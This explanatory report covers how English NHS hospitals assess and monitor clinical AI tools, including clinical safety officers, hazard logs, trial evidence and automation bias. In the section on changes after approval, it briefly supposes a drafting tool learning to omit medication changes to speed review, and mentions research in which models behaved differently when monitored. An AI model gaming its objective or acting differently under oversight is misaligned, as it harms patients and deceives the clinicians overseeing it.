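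Not everyone had received training by October 2024, partly because many sites scheduled it just before go-live. Some who had attended still lacked confidence and wanted practice on real cases. In the example, the tool missed 20 cancers in the hospital's local test. The trainer could mix these X-rays with healthy ones, show them all as unflagged and count how many cancers the readers found. Twenty is a small number, and people tend to concentrate harder when they know they are being tested, but if the readers found only 12, the hospital would have reason to doubt its most important control before any patient depended on it.

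### Approving go-live

Some trusts first ran the AI in "shadow mode", in which it analysed live scans but staff did not use the results for clinical decisions. This mainly tested whether data flowed correctly between systems. For the X-ray tool, it could also show what share of the cancers the tool misses are caught by readers who can't see its flags. The hospital needs that baseline to recognise a later fall to 60%. It also needs to know how many cancers were missed each year before the tool arrived, because 42 a year is a deterioration only if the earlier figure was lower.

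The CSO and senior managers can use these results to approve the tool, refuse it or ask for changes. They might ask for a lower detection threshold, even though it would cause more false alarms, or for a second person to read the X-rays the tool doesn't flag, which could use up all the time the hospital hoped to save.

In the Diagnostic Fund programme, infrequent committee meetings sometimes delayed approval. One trust's CSO joined an extended project meeting to go through the hazard documents, which led to faster approval. Attending lets the CSO question the supplier and the radiologists directly, but it also puts the CSO among people who want the product to go live. Ramsay and colleagues did not assess whether the quicker review was as thorough.

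The programme ran late. NHS England expected trusts to start using the tools in December 2023, but none did until spring 2024. By November 2024, the tools were in clinical use at 24 of the 66 trusts, and by June 2025 at 43. Safety approval was only one cause of the delay. Unsuccessful suppliers also challenged decisions, and many trusts had different imaging systems, so technicians often had to repeat the integration work at each one. One network avoided this because its trusts already shared the same systems. Another moved its trusts to a common platform during the programme, which delayed these tools but may help with future AI products.

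Project managers made a large difference. In trusts without one, clinicians and other staff arranged meetings and chased approvals on top of their usual work. Using non-specialists in these roles sometimes delayed go-live, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the researchers about the study's second phase.

### Monitoring after go-live

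The hospital must plan how it will monitor the tool, and NHS England's guide for general practice also mentions the need to keep a safety incident log. For the X-ray tool, the choice of data determines whether the hospital notices the extra missed cancers at all:

| Local data | When available | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Old X-rays with known diagnoses | Before go-live | The tool flags 80% of cancers, not 90% |
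| Training exercise with missed cancers | Before go-live | A rough estimate of how many misses readers catch |
| Number of flags | First week | Almost nothing: about 107 a week instead of 108 |
| Cancers that readers find on unflagged X-rays | First few months | Half as many again as the supplier's figures imply |
| Cancer diagnoses matched to earlier X-rays | About nine months at the earliest | Readers catch 60% of misses, and about 42 cancers a year get through |

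Most flags are false alarms, so their number barely changes if the tool starts missing an extra cancer each week. A sudden drop in flags would reveal a broken tool, but not this smaller decline. As the tool misses more cancers, readers find more without a flag, and a manager might mistake that increase for proof that the human check is working well.

The full answer comes only from the eventual diagnoses, which arrive slowly. In LungIMPACT, when both the AI and the reader had called an X-ray normal, the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 177 days. In its first three months, the example hospital's tool would miss about 26 cancers, and readers would catch about 16 of those. The confidence interval for the readers' catch rate would run from about 43% to 78%, just enough to cast doubt on the supplier's 80%. But many of the remaining diagnoses would take roughly another six months to arrive.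 By then, about 31 patients with cancer would have had a normal report, compared with about eight on the supplier's estimate.

Many trusts would find it difficult even to match cancers to earlier X-rays, because this means linking radiology data to cancer registrations, and Ramsay and colleagues found that linked data was not available everywhere. They thought following up cases where the AI and the reader disagreed would be useful, but said staff may find these cases hard to capture in a live service. Seven networks had trouble supplying baseline data quickly, even though the Diagnostic Fund made it a condition of payment. Much of that data was about efficiency, and the entries on cancer outcomes were incomplete.

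Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the researchers, told the Nuffield Trust that what surprised him most in the second phase of the study was "just how poorly equipped many trusts are" to monitor the impact of AI. Their ability to do so had apparently played no part in deciding which sites received funding. Where the team could measure it, the AI had prioritised about 90% of the images found to be highly suspicious for cancer. The supplier's similar figure in the example is a share of confirmed cancers, whereas this one is a share of suspicious images, so it leaves out any cancer that nobody suspected.

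### What close monitoring found in LungIMPACT

LungIMPACT had research staff to do the checking that most hospitals can't. The five trusts used qXR, a tool from Qure.ai, on 93,326 chest X-rays that GPs had requested. Readers could see the tool's findings every day, but it moved abnormal X-rays up the reading queue only on randomly chosen days.

The AI and the radiology report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30%. Experienced readers reviewed 26,505 of these and recommended action on 4,994, including 672 with suspected lung cancer. Doctors later diagnosed 232 lung cancers in that group. The trial's abstract gives a figure of 6,750 actionable cases, but this appears to include the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed. At a 30% disagreement rate, the hospital in the example would have about 300 disagreements a week. It would have to review a sample, or only those that might involve cancer.

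Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 people during the trial, and their results offer a rough check on the example's assumptions:

| | Reader reported an abnormality | Reader reported normal |
|---|---|---|
| AI found an abnormality | 450 | 53 |
| AI found none | 22 | 33 |

The AI found some abnormality in 503 of the 558, or 90%, the same rate the invented supplier claimed. But readers caught only 22 of the 55 it missed, or 40%, which is well below the supplier's 80% and even below the hospital's 60%. The comparison is imperfect, because some of these cancers may not have been visible on the X-ray, and an "abnormality" could be something other than the cancer. The trial also had no group of readers working without AI, so we can't tell from it whether trust in the tool made readers less careful. The result is still a good reason for hospitals to ask a supplier for evidence before accepting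 80%.

For the 53 cancers in the top right of the table, readers reported the X-ray as normal although the AI had found an abnormality. The example has so far ignored this hazard by assuming that readers accept every correct flag. The median time to diagnosis in these cases was 106 days, compared with 38 when both found an abnormality. If the same proportion of flagged cancers were reported as normal at the example hospital, about 44 of the 416 patients whose cancers the tool flags each year would get normal reports, roughly doubling the 42 already getting through. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few cases in which the reader had definitely made a mistake, so better reading alone might not prevent most of these delays. The hospital still needs to include them in its hazard log.

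False alarms make it easier to dismiss a correct flag. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with staff at the same five trusts, whose radiology departments had not used an AI tool before this one. Staff worried that the AI would report too many abnormalities and increase demand for CT scans. They also pointed out that the AI judged only the image, while they considered the patient's age, medical details and earlier X-rays.

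The trial also weakens the case for accepting these risks in return for faster diagnosis. Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without it, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading an X-ray sooner doesn't speed up diagnosis if the patient then has to wait for a CT scanner. The second phase of the Diagnostic Fund study likewise found better outcomes at trusts without major CT capacity problems. It found the AI cost-effective overall, but the health gains were negligible.

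### Updates, withdrawal and replacement

When the manufacturer releases a new version, the hospital should get the revised safety case and run the new version on the same 100 cancers. Even if the old version flagged 80 and the new one flags 85, the hospital should check whether the new version misses any the old one caught. Qure.ai did not update its software during LungIMPACT, so the trial provides no evidence on how well trusts handle updates.

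A hospital can also change the risk without any new software. Ramsay and colleagues expected sites to adjust the threshold for an abnormal result in the early stages, to control demand for further scans. If the CT department is overwhelmed, raising the threshold will reduce the number of scans, but the tool will probably miss more cancers. The CSO needs to reassess the hazard before anyone changes the setting. The same review should take place if the hospital gets new X-ray machines, changes its imaging system or gives emergency department staff access to the tool.

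A hospital also needs a plan for withdrawing the product, and it may not get to choose the date. One supplier in the Diagnostic Fund programme went bankrupt, and the trust had to stop using its tool. In the example, a sudden withdrawal would return eight cancers a week to the ordinary queue. Someone would have to tell every reader on the same day that the absence of a flag on an X-ray no longer means anything, and the hospital would need to keep the old results and safety documents in case a missed cancer was discovered later. In LungIMPACT, patients did not wait significantly longer for a diagnosis on days without prioritisation, which is some reassurance about the queue. But readers could still see the AI's findings on those days, so the trial can't show how they would cope without them.

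A hospital that replaces one tool with another can't rely on the old tool's results. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models*, a news report on a comparison of chest X-ray products, reports that tools designed for the same task frequently flagged different patients. Two products could each find 80% of the hospital's cancers but miss different people, so the replacement needs its own local test and DCB0160 assessment.

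## The clinical safety officer: duties, training and time

NHS England says that a CSO at either a manufacturer or a hospital must be a senior clinician with current professional registration, for example as a doctor or nurse, and sufficient training in clinical safety and risk management. The standards don't specify how many years of experience or hours of training a CSO needs. A consultant radiologist and a community pharmacist could therefore both qualify as CSO for the chest X-ray tool, although only the radiologist interprets X-rays routinely.

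The registration rule excludes some people who might do the job well, such as a safety engineer from the aviation industry or a statistician who tests medical AI. In a consultation on the standards that closed on 11 September 2026, NHS England asked whether experienced people without registration should be able to qualify through extra training or under supervision, and whether to keep the CSO requirement at all. The case for opening up the role is stronger for AI than for most software because much of the evidence is statistical. But a statistician is less likely to know how a tired radiologist treats an X-ray that the AI has not flagged, and has no clinical registration to lose if they approve a misleading safety case.

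### Who decides whether a product is safe enough

Besides approving the safety documents, the CSO makes sure that the organisation has a suitable safety process and follows it. Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer* says that accountability for the product's safety always sits with top management, although people often assume that the CSO is personally accountable. Safehand supplies CSOs under contract, so it has a reason to prefer this reading, but *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) reads the standards in the same way. The paper adds that if a product injured a patient, the lack of safety documents could help the patient argue that the hospital had been reckless.

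The division of responsibility is less clear inside hospitals, according to the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety risks in England. HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, published in May 2026, covers the software that acute hospitals use to prescribe medicines and record each dose. It did not study AI, but HSSIB thinks its findings may apply to other digital products.

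Between May 2025 and March 2026, the investigators visited six acute trusts, one of them virtually, and spoke to 29 staff, including executives, clinicians and contract managers. They also interviewed manufacturers and national bodies, and searched 540,646 records in the NHS's national database of patient safety events. They mapped which organisation was supposed to control each risk and how it would find out if the control failed. The investigation covered how trusts buy the software and how they learn from problems once it is in use, but not staff training or local configuration. Because it visited only six trusts, it can show what can go wrong with the CSO role but not how often this happens.

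NHS England's clinical informatics team told HSSIB that a hospital's CSO is accountable for "articulating the risk". The CSO describes the product, its hazards, the controls and the residual risk, and the trust's executives then decide whether to go ahead. But NHS England's consultation paper describes CSOs as providing "clinical sign-off that the technology can be used safely in practice", which sounds much more like a decision. Some HSSIB interviewees spoke of "grey areas" between CSOs and executives, and hoped the review of the standards would settle them.

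The two descriptions are compatible if the CSO approves the safety case and the executives approve the go-live. Suppose the X-ray tool's safety case report says that readers catch 80% of the cancers the tool misses, but the hospital's own checks suggest 60%. The CSO can refuse to approve the report until someone corrects it. If the CSO still thinks 42 missed cancers a year is too many once the report is accurate, the CSO should tell the executives, but they may accept the risk. If the executives switch the tool on without an approved safety case, the hospital departs from DCB0160, but the standard gives the CSO no power to switch it off.

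This arrangement relies on executives understanding what the CSO tells them. HSSIB recommends that trusts ask how they make sure the executive team knows it is responsible for digital clinical safety, which suggests that some teams may not know. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS's digital blind spot*, argue that clinical leaders can't oversee what they don't understand, and want health care providers to have basic training in digital health and AI governance.

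### The supplier's officer and the hospital's

The two CSOs have the same title but quite different jobs:

| | Supplier's CSO | Hospital's CSO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | DCB0129 | DCB0160 |
| Workload | One product or a few, with one safety case for all customers | Every product in scope, with a separate local assessment for each |
| Knows most about | The model, its tests and its updates | The staff, the patients and the local IT |
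| Hears about harm | When a customer reports it | From colleagues and local incident reports |
| Pressure to approve | Sales and release dates | Funding deadlines and colleagues who want the product |

The boundary between the manufacturer's job and the hospital's isn't always clear. Several manufacturers of prescribing software told HSSIB that they were responsible for safety only until a hospital configured the product, after which the hospital owned the risk. HSSIB contrasts this with civil aviation, where the manufacturer must approve any change to safety-critical software, including its configuration. If a hospital raised the X-ray tool's detection threshold under the arrangement these manufacturers described, its CSO would have to judge the effect on a model that an outside company built and tested.

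Local changes to software can be dangerous. HSSIB's predecessor investigated the case of a four-year-old girl who received ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner on five occasions over one weekend. A scan later showed a new bleed in her brain. The trust had adapted its adult prescribing software for children, but staff did not have a clear, shared understanding of the hazards this created. In 2022, the predecessor recommended that national organisations promote trusts' responsibilities for safety cases and CSOs. HSSIB found some progress by 2026, but said that trusts needed more support.

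The hospital's CSO also depends on the supplier for information. Trust staff told HSSIB that some manufacturers refused to share their DCB0129 documents before the contract was signed, citing confidentiality or intellectual property. Some wanted a non-disclosure agreement even afterwards. When a manufacturer upgraded a product, it might send only a note of the changes, not a new safety case. Trusts often left their CSOs to sort this out. One CSO said that procurement teams may not help get the documents before purchase, and that the hospital often has no leverage afterwards. A CSO could learn almost nothing from a note reading "improved model" about whether an AI tool now misses different cancers.

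### Conflicts of interest

A supplier's CSO has a conflict of interest, because they can delay a product that pays their salary. The problem is greatest at a small company, where the CSO may also be a founder or hold shares. A hospital's CSO has no stake in the sale, but may report to the executive who chose the product. If the CSO is also the chief clinical information officer, the senior clinician who leads on digital projects, they may be assessing a project they proposed.

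Some organisations use a contractor instead. NHS England will not certify a supplier of primary care systems as meeting its clinical safety standard unless the supplier has a CSO. Safehand's *What is a Clinical Safety Officer?* says that many companies and NHS organisations lack the time and resources to train their own clinicians in safety engineering, and that the firm acts for more than 160 manufacturers and healthcare organisations. 8fold Governance's *Clinical Safety Officer (CSO) Support* offers officers who work alongside regulatory and risk specialists. Both are sales pages, but the advantages of using a contractor are plausible. A contractor who has seen dozens of hazard logs should notice a missing hazard sooner than a nurse writing their first one, and can afford to lose one client over a refusal to sign off.

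The client still pays the contractor, though, and can look for another who raises fewer objections. A contractor is also less likely than an in-house officer to hear from night staff that the link to the imaging system keeps failing. A firm that works for both suppliers and hospitals could act for both sides of the same sale and end up checking its own safety case. A hospital should ask a contractor about this conflict of interest before signing.

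Oskrochi and colleagues want CSOs to have the same kind of independence as data protection officers. Data protection law bars an organisation from telling its data protection officer how to do the job, and from dismissing or penalising them for doing it. The two safety standards give CSOs no such protection. This protection would help an employee more than a contractor, whose client could let the contract run out.

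### How much time officers have

HSSIB found that CSOs "may not be adequately resourced", which limits how much they can do about the risks of prescribing software. It also found that trusts differ in how they interpret and carry out the CSO's responsibilities. The report doesn't give the hours that CSOs worked at the six trusts or describe each trust's arrangement.

The best figures come from freedom of information requests that Oskrochi and colleagues sent in early 2025 to NHS trusts and integrated care boards (which plan regional services). BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, a press release from August 2026, summarises the researchers' follow-up analysis. Of the 211 organisations that replied, 163 gave data on CSO hours. They averaged about one full-time post each, with 1.3 at trusts and 0.4 at care boards. Comments from the organisations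 suggested that these figures were too high, because most CSOs did the work alongside another job. Another 22 organisations couldn't say how much time they spent on the standards.

Trusts in the original survey reported an average of 107 digital products. With about 220 working days in a year, 1.3 full-time officers would have less than three days a year for each product. A few trusts with very long lists raise that average, but even at the median of 49 products, the officers would have only about six days for each. An old, stable system may need less time, but the X-ray tool would need far more in its first year because of the local tests and the months of follow-up.

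Eleven organisations said that the CSO role was part of a senior leader's job, such as associate medical director or chief nurse. One clear benefit is that an associate medical director can go directly to an executive and be heard. But the study describes these leaders as the people "with the least available time" for the work, and notes that they get less chance to gain experience of it.

CSOs reported similar problems in a 2024 survey by the CSO Council, a professional network. Digital Health's *Digital clinical safety in the UK* (2025), which introduces a white paper based on the survey, lists too little capacity, weak support from senior leaders and colleagues who did not understand the role. Pressure to finish quickly could also turn the standards into a "tick-box" exercise. The summary gives no percentages, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer, but the findings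 are consistent with the freedom of information replies.

Sharing work between trusts would save some of this time. Staff told HSSIB that "each organisation seems to have to reinvent the wheel", and suggested a national draft hazard log that each trust could adapt.

### Training and qualifications

Oskrochi and colleagues estimate that CSOs typically receive 9 to 12 hours of training before they qualify, much of it in online modules they complete alone. The estimate is based on the researchers' own experience, not a survey, and excludes what the officers learned as clinicians. Even so, that is very little training for someone assessing AI. It would barely cover the standards themselves, and a CSO reviewing the X-ray tool also needs to understand confidence intervals, detection thresholds and the evidence on how readers behave.

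The researchers say that the effective CSOs they have known understood the technology, had enough clinical experience to see how it would affect care, and had the confidence to challenge senior people at awkward moments, such as during a purchase. They propose a tiered system in which an officer's experience determines which products they can assess. A new CSO might start with an appointment reminder service and take on the X-ray tool only after several simpler safety cases.

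The proposal has a drawback that the researchers say little about. A trust's only CSO, working part-time, might not be qualified for its riskiest product, and the trust would then have to hire a contractor or wait for another trust's officer. Tiers would probably work best if neighbouring trusts shared their experienced CSOs. Some of the researchers could also benefit if the profession were better recognised. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that Oskrochi is head of safety at the consultancy Curistica, and that his co-author Keith Grimes is its founder and CSO.

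While researchers were asking for more training, NHS England removed one of the few fixed training requirements for suppliers. The old DTAC form required a supplier's named CSO to have taken NHS Digital's training, but the form that replaced it on 6 April 2026 does not. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* says the revision followed consultation with industry, cut the number of questions by a quarter and removed overlaps with other rules, but gives no specific reason for dropping the training requirement.

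The change may have a practical explanation. NHS Digital no longer exists, and NHS England told HSSIB that it was moving CSO training from a national course to regional digital skills networks. A rule naming the old provider would soon have made little sense. DCB0129 still requires a supplier's CSO to be suitably trained, but a buyer can no longer infer from a completed DTAC form that the officer took a particular course. The buyer should therefore ask what training the officer has had and how many safety cases the officer has written.

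NHS England plans a formal curriculum for CSOs and may add accreditation to check that they stay competent. HSSIB thinks this could help give every organisation a minimum level of skill. Existing training runs from an "essential" level, open to all staff, to practitioner level. NHS England's *Digital clinical safety strategy* aims to train more than 1,000 staff in the essentials and more than 200 new CSOs. Even if those 200 all went to trusts and care boards, the 239 organisations in the freedom of information survey would get fewer than one each. An accredited officer with half a day a week would still not have time to test an AI tool properly, so the curriculum will achieve little unless trusts also protect the officer's hours. NHS England's consultation lists protected time among the support that CSOs might need.

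### Specialist AI posts

There is little direct evidence on how confident CSOs feel about assessing AI. The freedom of information survey covered documents and hours, and the published summary of the CSO Council's survey doesn't mention AI. The closest evidence comes from 11 focus groups that NHS England held between January and July 2025 with CSOs, manufacturers, care providers and other experts. All the groups identified gaps in the standards, including the governance of AI, and participants worried that CSOs' skills and support vary between organisations. CSOs who feel unsure about AI may therefore lack guidance as well as training.

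At least one large trust, Guy's and St Thomas' in London, has a specialist AI Safety Lead, Anil Mistry, who spoke on a panel at the 2026 Patient Safety Forum. The account by the charity Patient Safety Learning doesn't cover his duties or whether he approves safety cases, so the post can't yet serve as a model for other trusts. A specialist who advised the CSO could check the supplier's statistics and leave the CSO to judge the effect on care. NHS England has consulted on whether the standards should define a broadly similar supporting role.

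The specialist would still need a colleague who knows the wards. Basil Bekdash, the CSO at Sheffield Children's hospital trust, told the same panel that it is best to test AI systems with the staff who are least comfortable with technology, since their main job is to look after patients. A hospital that tested the X-ray tool only with its keenest radiologists would learn little about how a weekend locum would use it.

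## Why AI products are hard to assess with this method

A CSO with plenty of time and training would still find an AI product harder to assess than an electronic record system. In *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025), Khozam, a pharmacist who leads on electronic prescribing at a London trust, argues that the two standards rest on three assumptions: that software behaves consistently, that testing reveals all the risks, and that a product works in use as it did in testing. Khozam says AI breaks all three. This is a little unfair, because the standards require monitoring after go-live to catch what testing misses. But a product is much easier to assess when the assumptions roughly hold, and they often don't hold for AI.

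### Errors that nobody can simply fix

If a prescribing system rounds a dose wrongly, it will do so every time someone enters that dose, and a programmer can find and correct the faulty line of code. An image model may miss one tumour and then find a very similar one in the next patient. Its developers have no such line to correct, though they can add training data and measure the error rate again. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) says it is hard to know how to change a model to fix a problem found in testing.

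It is hard to know which patients an AI model will get wrong, and they may have something in common. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6% of the patients in its data, so its impressive overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well it works for women. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, raises a different difficulty, that identical inputs can produce different outputs. This is true of many language models, but a fixed image model normally gives the same answer to the same image.

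An AI tool's average detection rate can hide a serious weakness in one group of patients. Suppose a tool detects 95% of cases in four-fifths of patients and 70% in the remaining fifth. Its overall rate is 90%. A test on 100 cases would include about 20 from the smaller group. If the tool found 14 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate in that group would run from about 48% to 85%. A hazard log with a single row for missed cases would show the 90% and omit the smaller group. The team needs a separate row for that group, and probably a larger test.

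Even the answers a test treats as correct can be doubtful. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which the same model's measured errors fell by 30% when three retinal specialists settled each diagnosis by discussion instead of by majority vote.

### Likelihood depends on the hospital

The risk matrix needs a likelihood, but a hospital can't work one out from the type of AI product it is buying, and the supplier's figure may be badly wrong at another hospital. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that when independent researchers checked the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool that warns of sepsis, it detected 33% of cases and only 12% of its warnings were right. Another sepsis tool, TREWS, did much better. In a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on its alerts within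 three hours than when they didn't, although the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

The hospital's practices also affect the result. Hawkins and colleagues point out that models predicting deaths among intensive care patients with COVID-19 are very sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which change with demand. If a hospital runs short of beds and admits only its sickest patients, the model is used on a different population from the one it was trained on.

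Local testing can help a service rate a hazard, but it is slow for rare events. *To explain or not to explain?* examines an AI system that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. Fewer than 1% of the calls involve one, so a service would need more than 10,000 calls to test the system on 100 cases. Until it has tested that many, a "medium" rating in its hazard log is largely a guess.

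### Changes after approval

A model's performance can change without anyone touching the software when the patients, equipment or clinical practice around it change. This is called drift. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using statistics to check whether the inputs still resemble the training data. A hospital could do this within days, without waiting for diagnoses. The check would reveal that a new scanner produces unusual images, but not whether the model misreads them.

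Suppliers also change their products, and Khozam warns that background upgrades can alter a model's behaviour without clinical staff knowing. If a supplier uses another company's model, that company might replace it overnight, and the safety case would no longer describe the product in use. Gigiu wants suppliers to keep version records of a language model's prompts and safety filters as well, because changing either can affect the model's behaviour.

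Khozam proposes that trusts log every generated letter or summary, review them over time for changes in tone or meaning, and plan how to return to the manual system. Trusts could add a simpler check by running the same 50 fictional consultations through the product each week. A language model's output varies from run to run, so staff would need to repeat each consultation several times to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

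Khozam gives no figures for how often drift or silent upgrades affect NHS products, so the risk is plausible but its size is unknown. In a more speculative example, a tool that drafts discharge summaries might learn that leaving out details speeds up review, and start omitting medication changes. That could happen only if the product kept learning from how staff responded to its drafts, and a CSO can ask the supplier whether it does. Khozam also cites research in which advanced models behaved differently when monitored, but that evidence comes from AI safety experiments, not clinical products.

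### Text that reads well and is wrong

A tool that flags scans can make two kinds of error, missing a disease or reporting one that isn't there. A clinic letter written by an AI tool might contain 40 statements, any of which could be wrong, and it could also leave something out. A hazard log can't have a row for every possible error, so the team has to group them, for example into invented findings, omissions, wrong doses and statements attached to the wrong person. The team then has to find out how often each group occurs and how much harm it could do.

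Errors in older software are often obvious, such as an empty field or an impossible date. When a language model writes "No known allergies", the entry looks the same whether the patient said it or the model made it up. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that the fluent explanations that come with a language model's advice make it seem more credible. Omissions are even harder to spot, because the reader has to remember what was left out.

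### How well clinicians catch the errors

The usual control for all these hazards is to have a clinician check the output, and this was the main safeguard in the Diagnostic Fund programme. Its weakness is automation bias, which psychologists attribute largely to attention. Checking takes effort and the machine is usually right, so busy people turn their attention to other things. The effect is stronger when the output is harder to verify.

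*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

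Doctors did better in Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The study gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 written questions each. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer 31 times, or 65%. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the doctors were not simply deferring to the machine. But the result depended heavily on whether the doctor thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer:

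| Doctor's view of the citations | Kept the correct answer | Switched to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI | 8 | 15 |
| None supports the AI | 23 | 2 |

These counts show why a single catch rate in a hazard log can mislead. If the supplier fixed all 25 errors in the bottom row, the AI would make about half as many errors, but the number that misled a doctor would fall only from 17 to 15. The catch rate would drop from 65% to 35% without any change in the doctors' behaviour, because only the convincing errors would be left. The exact percentages could be well off, because the numbers are small and the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder.

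Pathologists changed their minds less often in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where they judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and introducing one in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, but this is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared with the 35% of dermatology cases in which doctors gave up a correct answer. Time pressure didn't make switches to a wrong answer more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

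The mammography and dermatology results may differ because the dermatologists had to commit to an answer first. If so, this supports the imaging networks' rule that readers finish their own assessment before they look at the AI's. The rule can't protect a doctor who checks an AI-drafted letter and has no draft of their own to compare it with. None of these experiments tested AI-written notes or ordinary hospital work. Wrong advice was also far more common in the mammography study than it should be in an approved product, and people probably check less carefully when errors are rare.

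Bad advice from people misleads clinicians too. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an earlier experiment in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate regardless of its label. Adding a second human reader is therefore only a partial solution if that reader sees the first reader's opinion.

### Who takes the blame

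A hazard log that lists "clinician checks the output" also makes the clinician responsible for that check. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) argues that the person nearest to an AI system can become a "liability sink", who takes the blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand. The manufacturer can point to its safety case as evidence that it took reasonable care, and the many companies that supplied data, software and models can each point to the others. The doctor is easier to blame because their signature is on the letter.

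Doctors already sign letters that secretaries type and junior colleagues draft, and it is reasonable to expect them to read what they sign. A doctor who has seen the patient is well placed to notice a mistake. The argument against relying on clinicians to catch errors is stronger when the control depends on something people can't do reliably. If experienced radiologists give the wrong rating most of the time when the AI is wrong, a supplier that relies on them to correct it has moved the risk to them without reducing it much.

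Ryan and colleagues propose that teams write down who is responsible for each decision, action or omission, then look for tasks that nobody has, that two people have or that nobody has communicated. They hope this will prevent accidents and protect people from unfair blame. For the letter-drafting tool, the team might find that the doctor must check every letter, that the manager who sets clinic times has allowed no time for it, and that nobody has to tell the doctor when the model changes. The hospital's CSO can test a control that depends on a doctor's attention by checking that someone is responsible for providing the time.

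### AMLAS: an argument for the model itself

The University of York developed AMLAS to help teams argue that a machine-learning component is safe. Its authors include Ibrahim Habli, who worked on the 2018 study of NHS safety cases, and Sean White of NHS Digital commented on a draft. It has six stages, which Hawkins and colleagues illustrate with examples from medicine, driving and aviation:

1. Scoping. The team starts with the hazards of the whole service and decides which safety requirements the model must meet. For cancer screening, this depends on where the model fits into the patient's care and how closely an independent clinician checks its output. The team should consider automation bias at this point.
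2. Safety requirements. The team turns these into figures that someone can test, such as a minimum rate of cancers detected and a maximum rate of false alarms. It must also set requirements for robustness, meaning performance on inputs that differ a little from the training data, such as an X-ray rotated by up to 15 degrees.
3. Data. The team specifies what the data must contain and checks that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A tool for UK hospitals needs images like those from the machines that UK hospitals use. This is where someone should have noticed that 93.6% of the kidney patients were men.
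4. Learning. The developers build candidate models, test them and record why they chose one and where they set its threshold. They look at which errors it makes as well as how many. In one eye-disease example, the model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, while a specialist did so 20 times.
5. Verification. People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on data that the developers have never seen, looking for realistic ways to make it fail. Each safety requirement needs at least one such check.
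6. Deployment. The team connects the model to the rest of the system and tests it in realistic situations, for example in a six-month hospital trial where clinicians can override it. It lists the wrong outputs it expects, plans how the system will cope with them and monitors whether its assumptions still hold. It repeats this stage for every update.

At each stage, the team fills in a template that links a claim, such as "the data are sufficient", to the evidence for it. The templates are much more specific than DCB0129 about what an AI supplier should produce, but they also take a lot of work to complete. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to emergency braking in cars, lists 34 separate pieces of evidence.

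AMLAS covers only the model. It doesn't set the acceptable level of risk, which has to come from clinicians or regulators, so a team would use it within a DCB0129 safety case. It focuses mainly on models that learn once from labelled examples, especially those that sort things into categories. A tool that drafts letters has no short list of right answers, which makes the second stage much harder.

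*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022) applied the method to the AI Clinician, which advises on treating sepsis in intensive care. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed that project and 21 others that York's programme had supported. They thought the sepsis team should have looked more, at several stages, at the people and work around the AI. This criticism carries some weight because Habli helped to write AMLAS.

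### ASSIST: a safety case for emergency calls

Preston and colleagues found that only one of the 22 projects, ASSIST, used a method for understanding the whole working environment. ASSIST took place at the Welsh Ambulance Service, not in England, but the team planned its safety case around DCB0129 and DCB0160. The product, from the Danish company Corti, listens to emergency calls and alerts the call handler to a possible cardiac arrest. Handlers miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests, and each minute of delay before defibrillation cuts the chance of survival by about 10%.

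Studies of past calls in Denmark and Sweden found that the AI outperformed the handlers. In a later Danish trial, however, handlers who received its alerts did no better overall than handlers without them. Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues suggest in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (2022) that too many false alarms may have made the handlers lose trust in the AI, or that these handlers were already too good to improve much. If the handlers did ignore correct alerts, that is the opposite of automation bias, and a hazard log needs to cover both.

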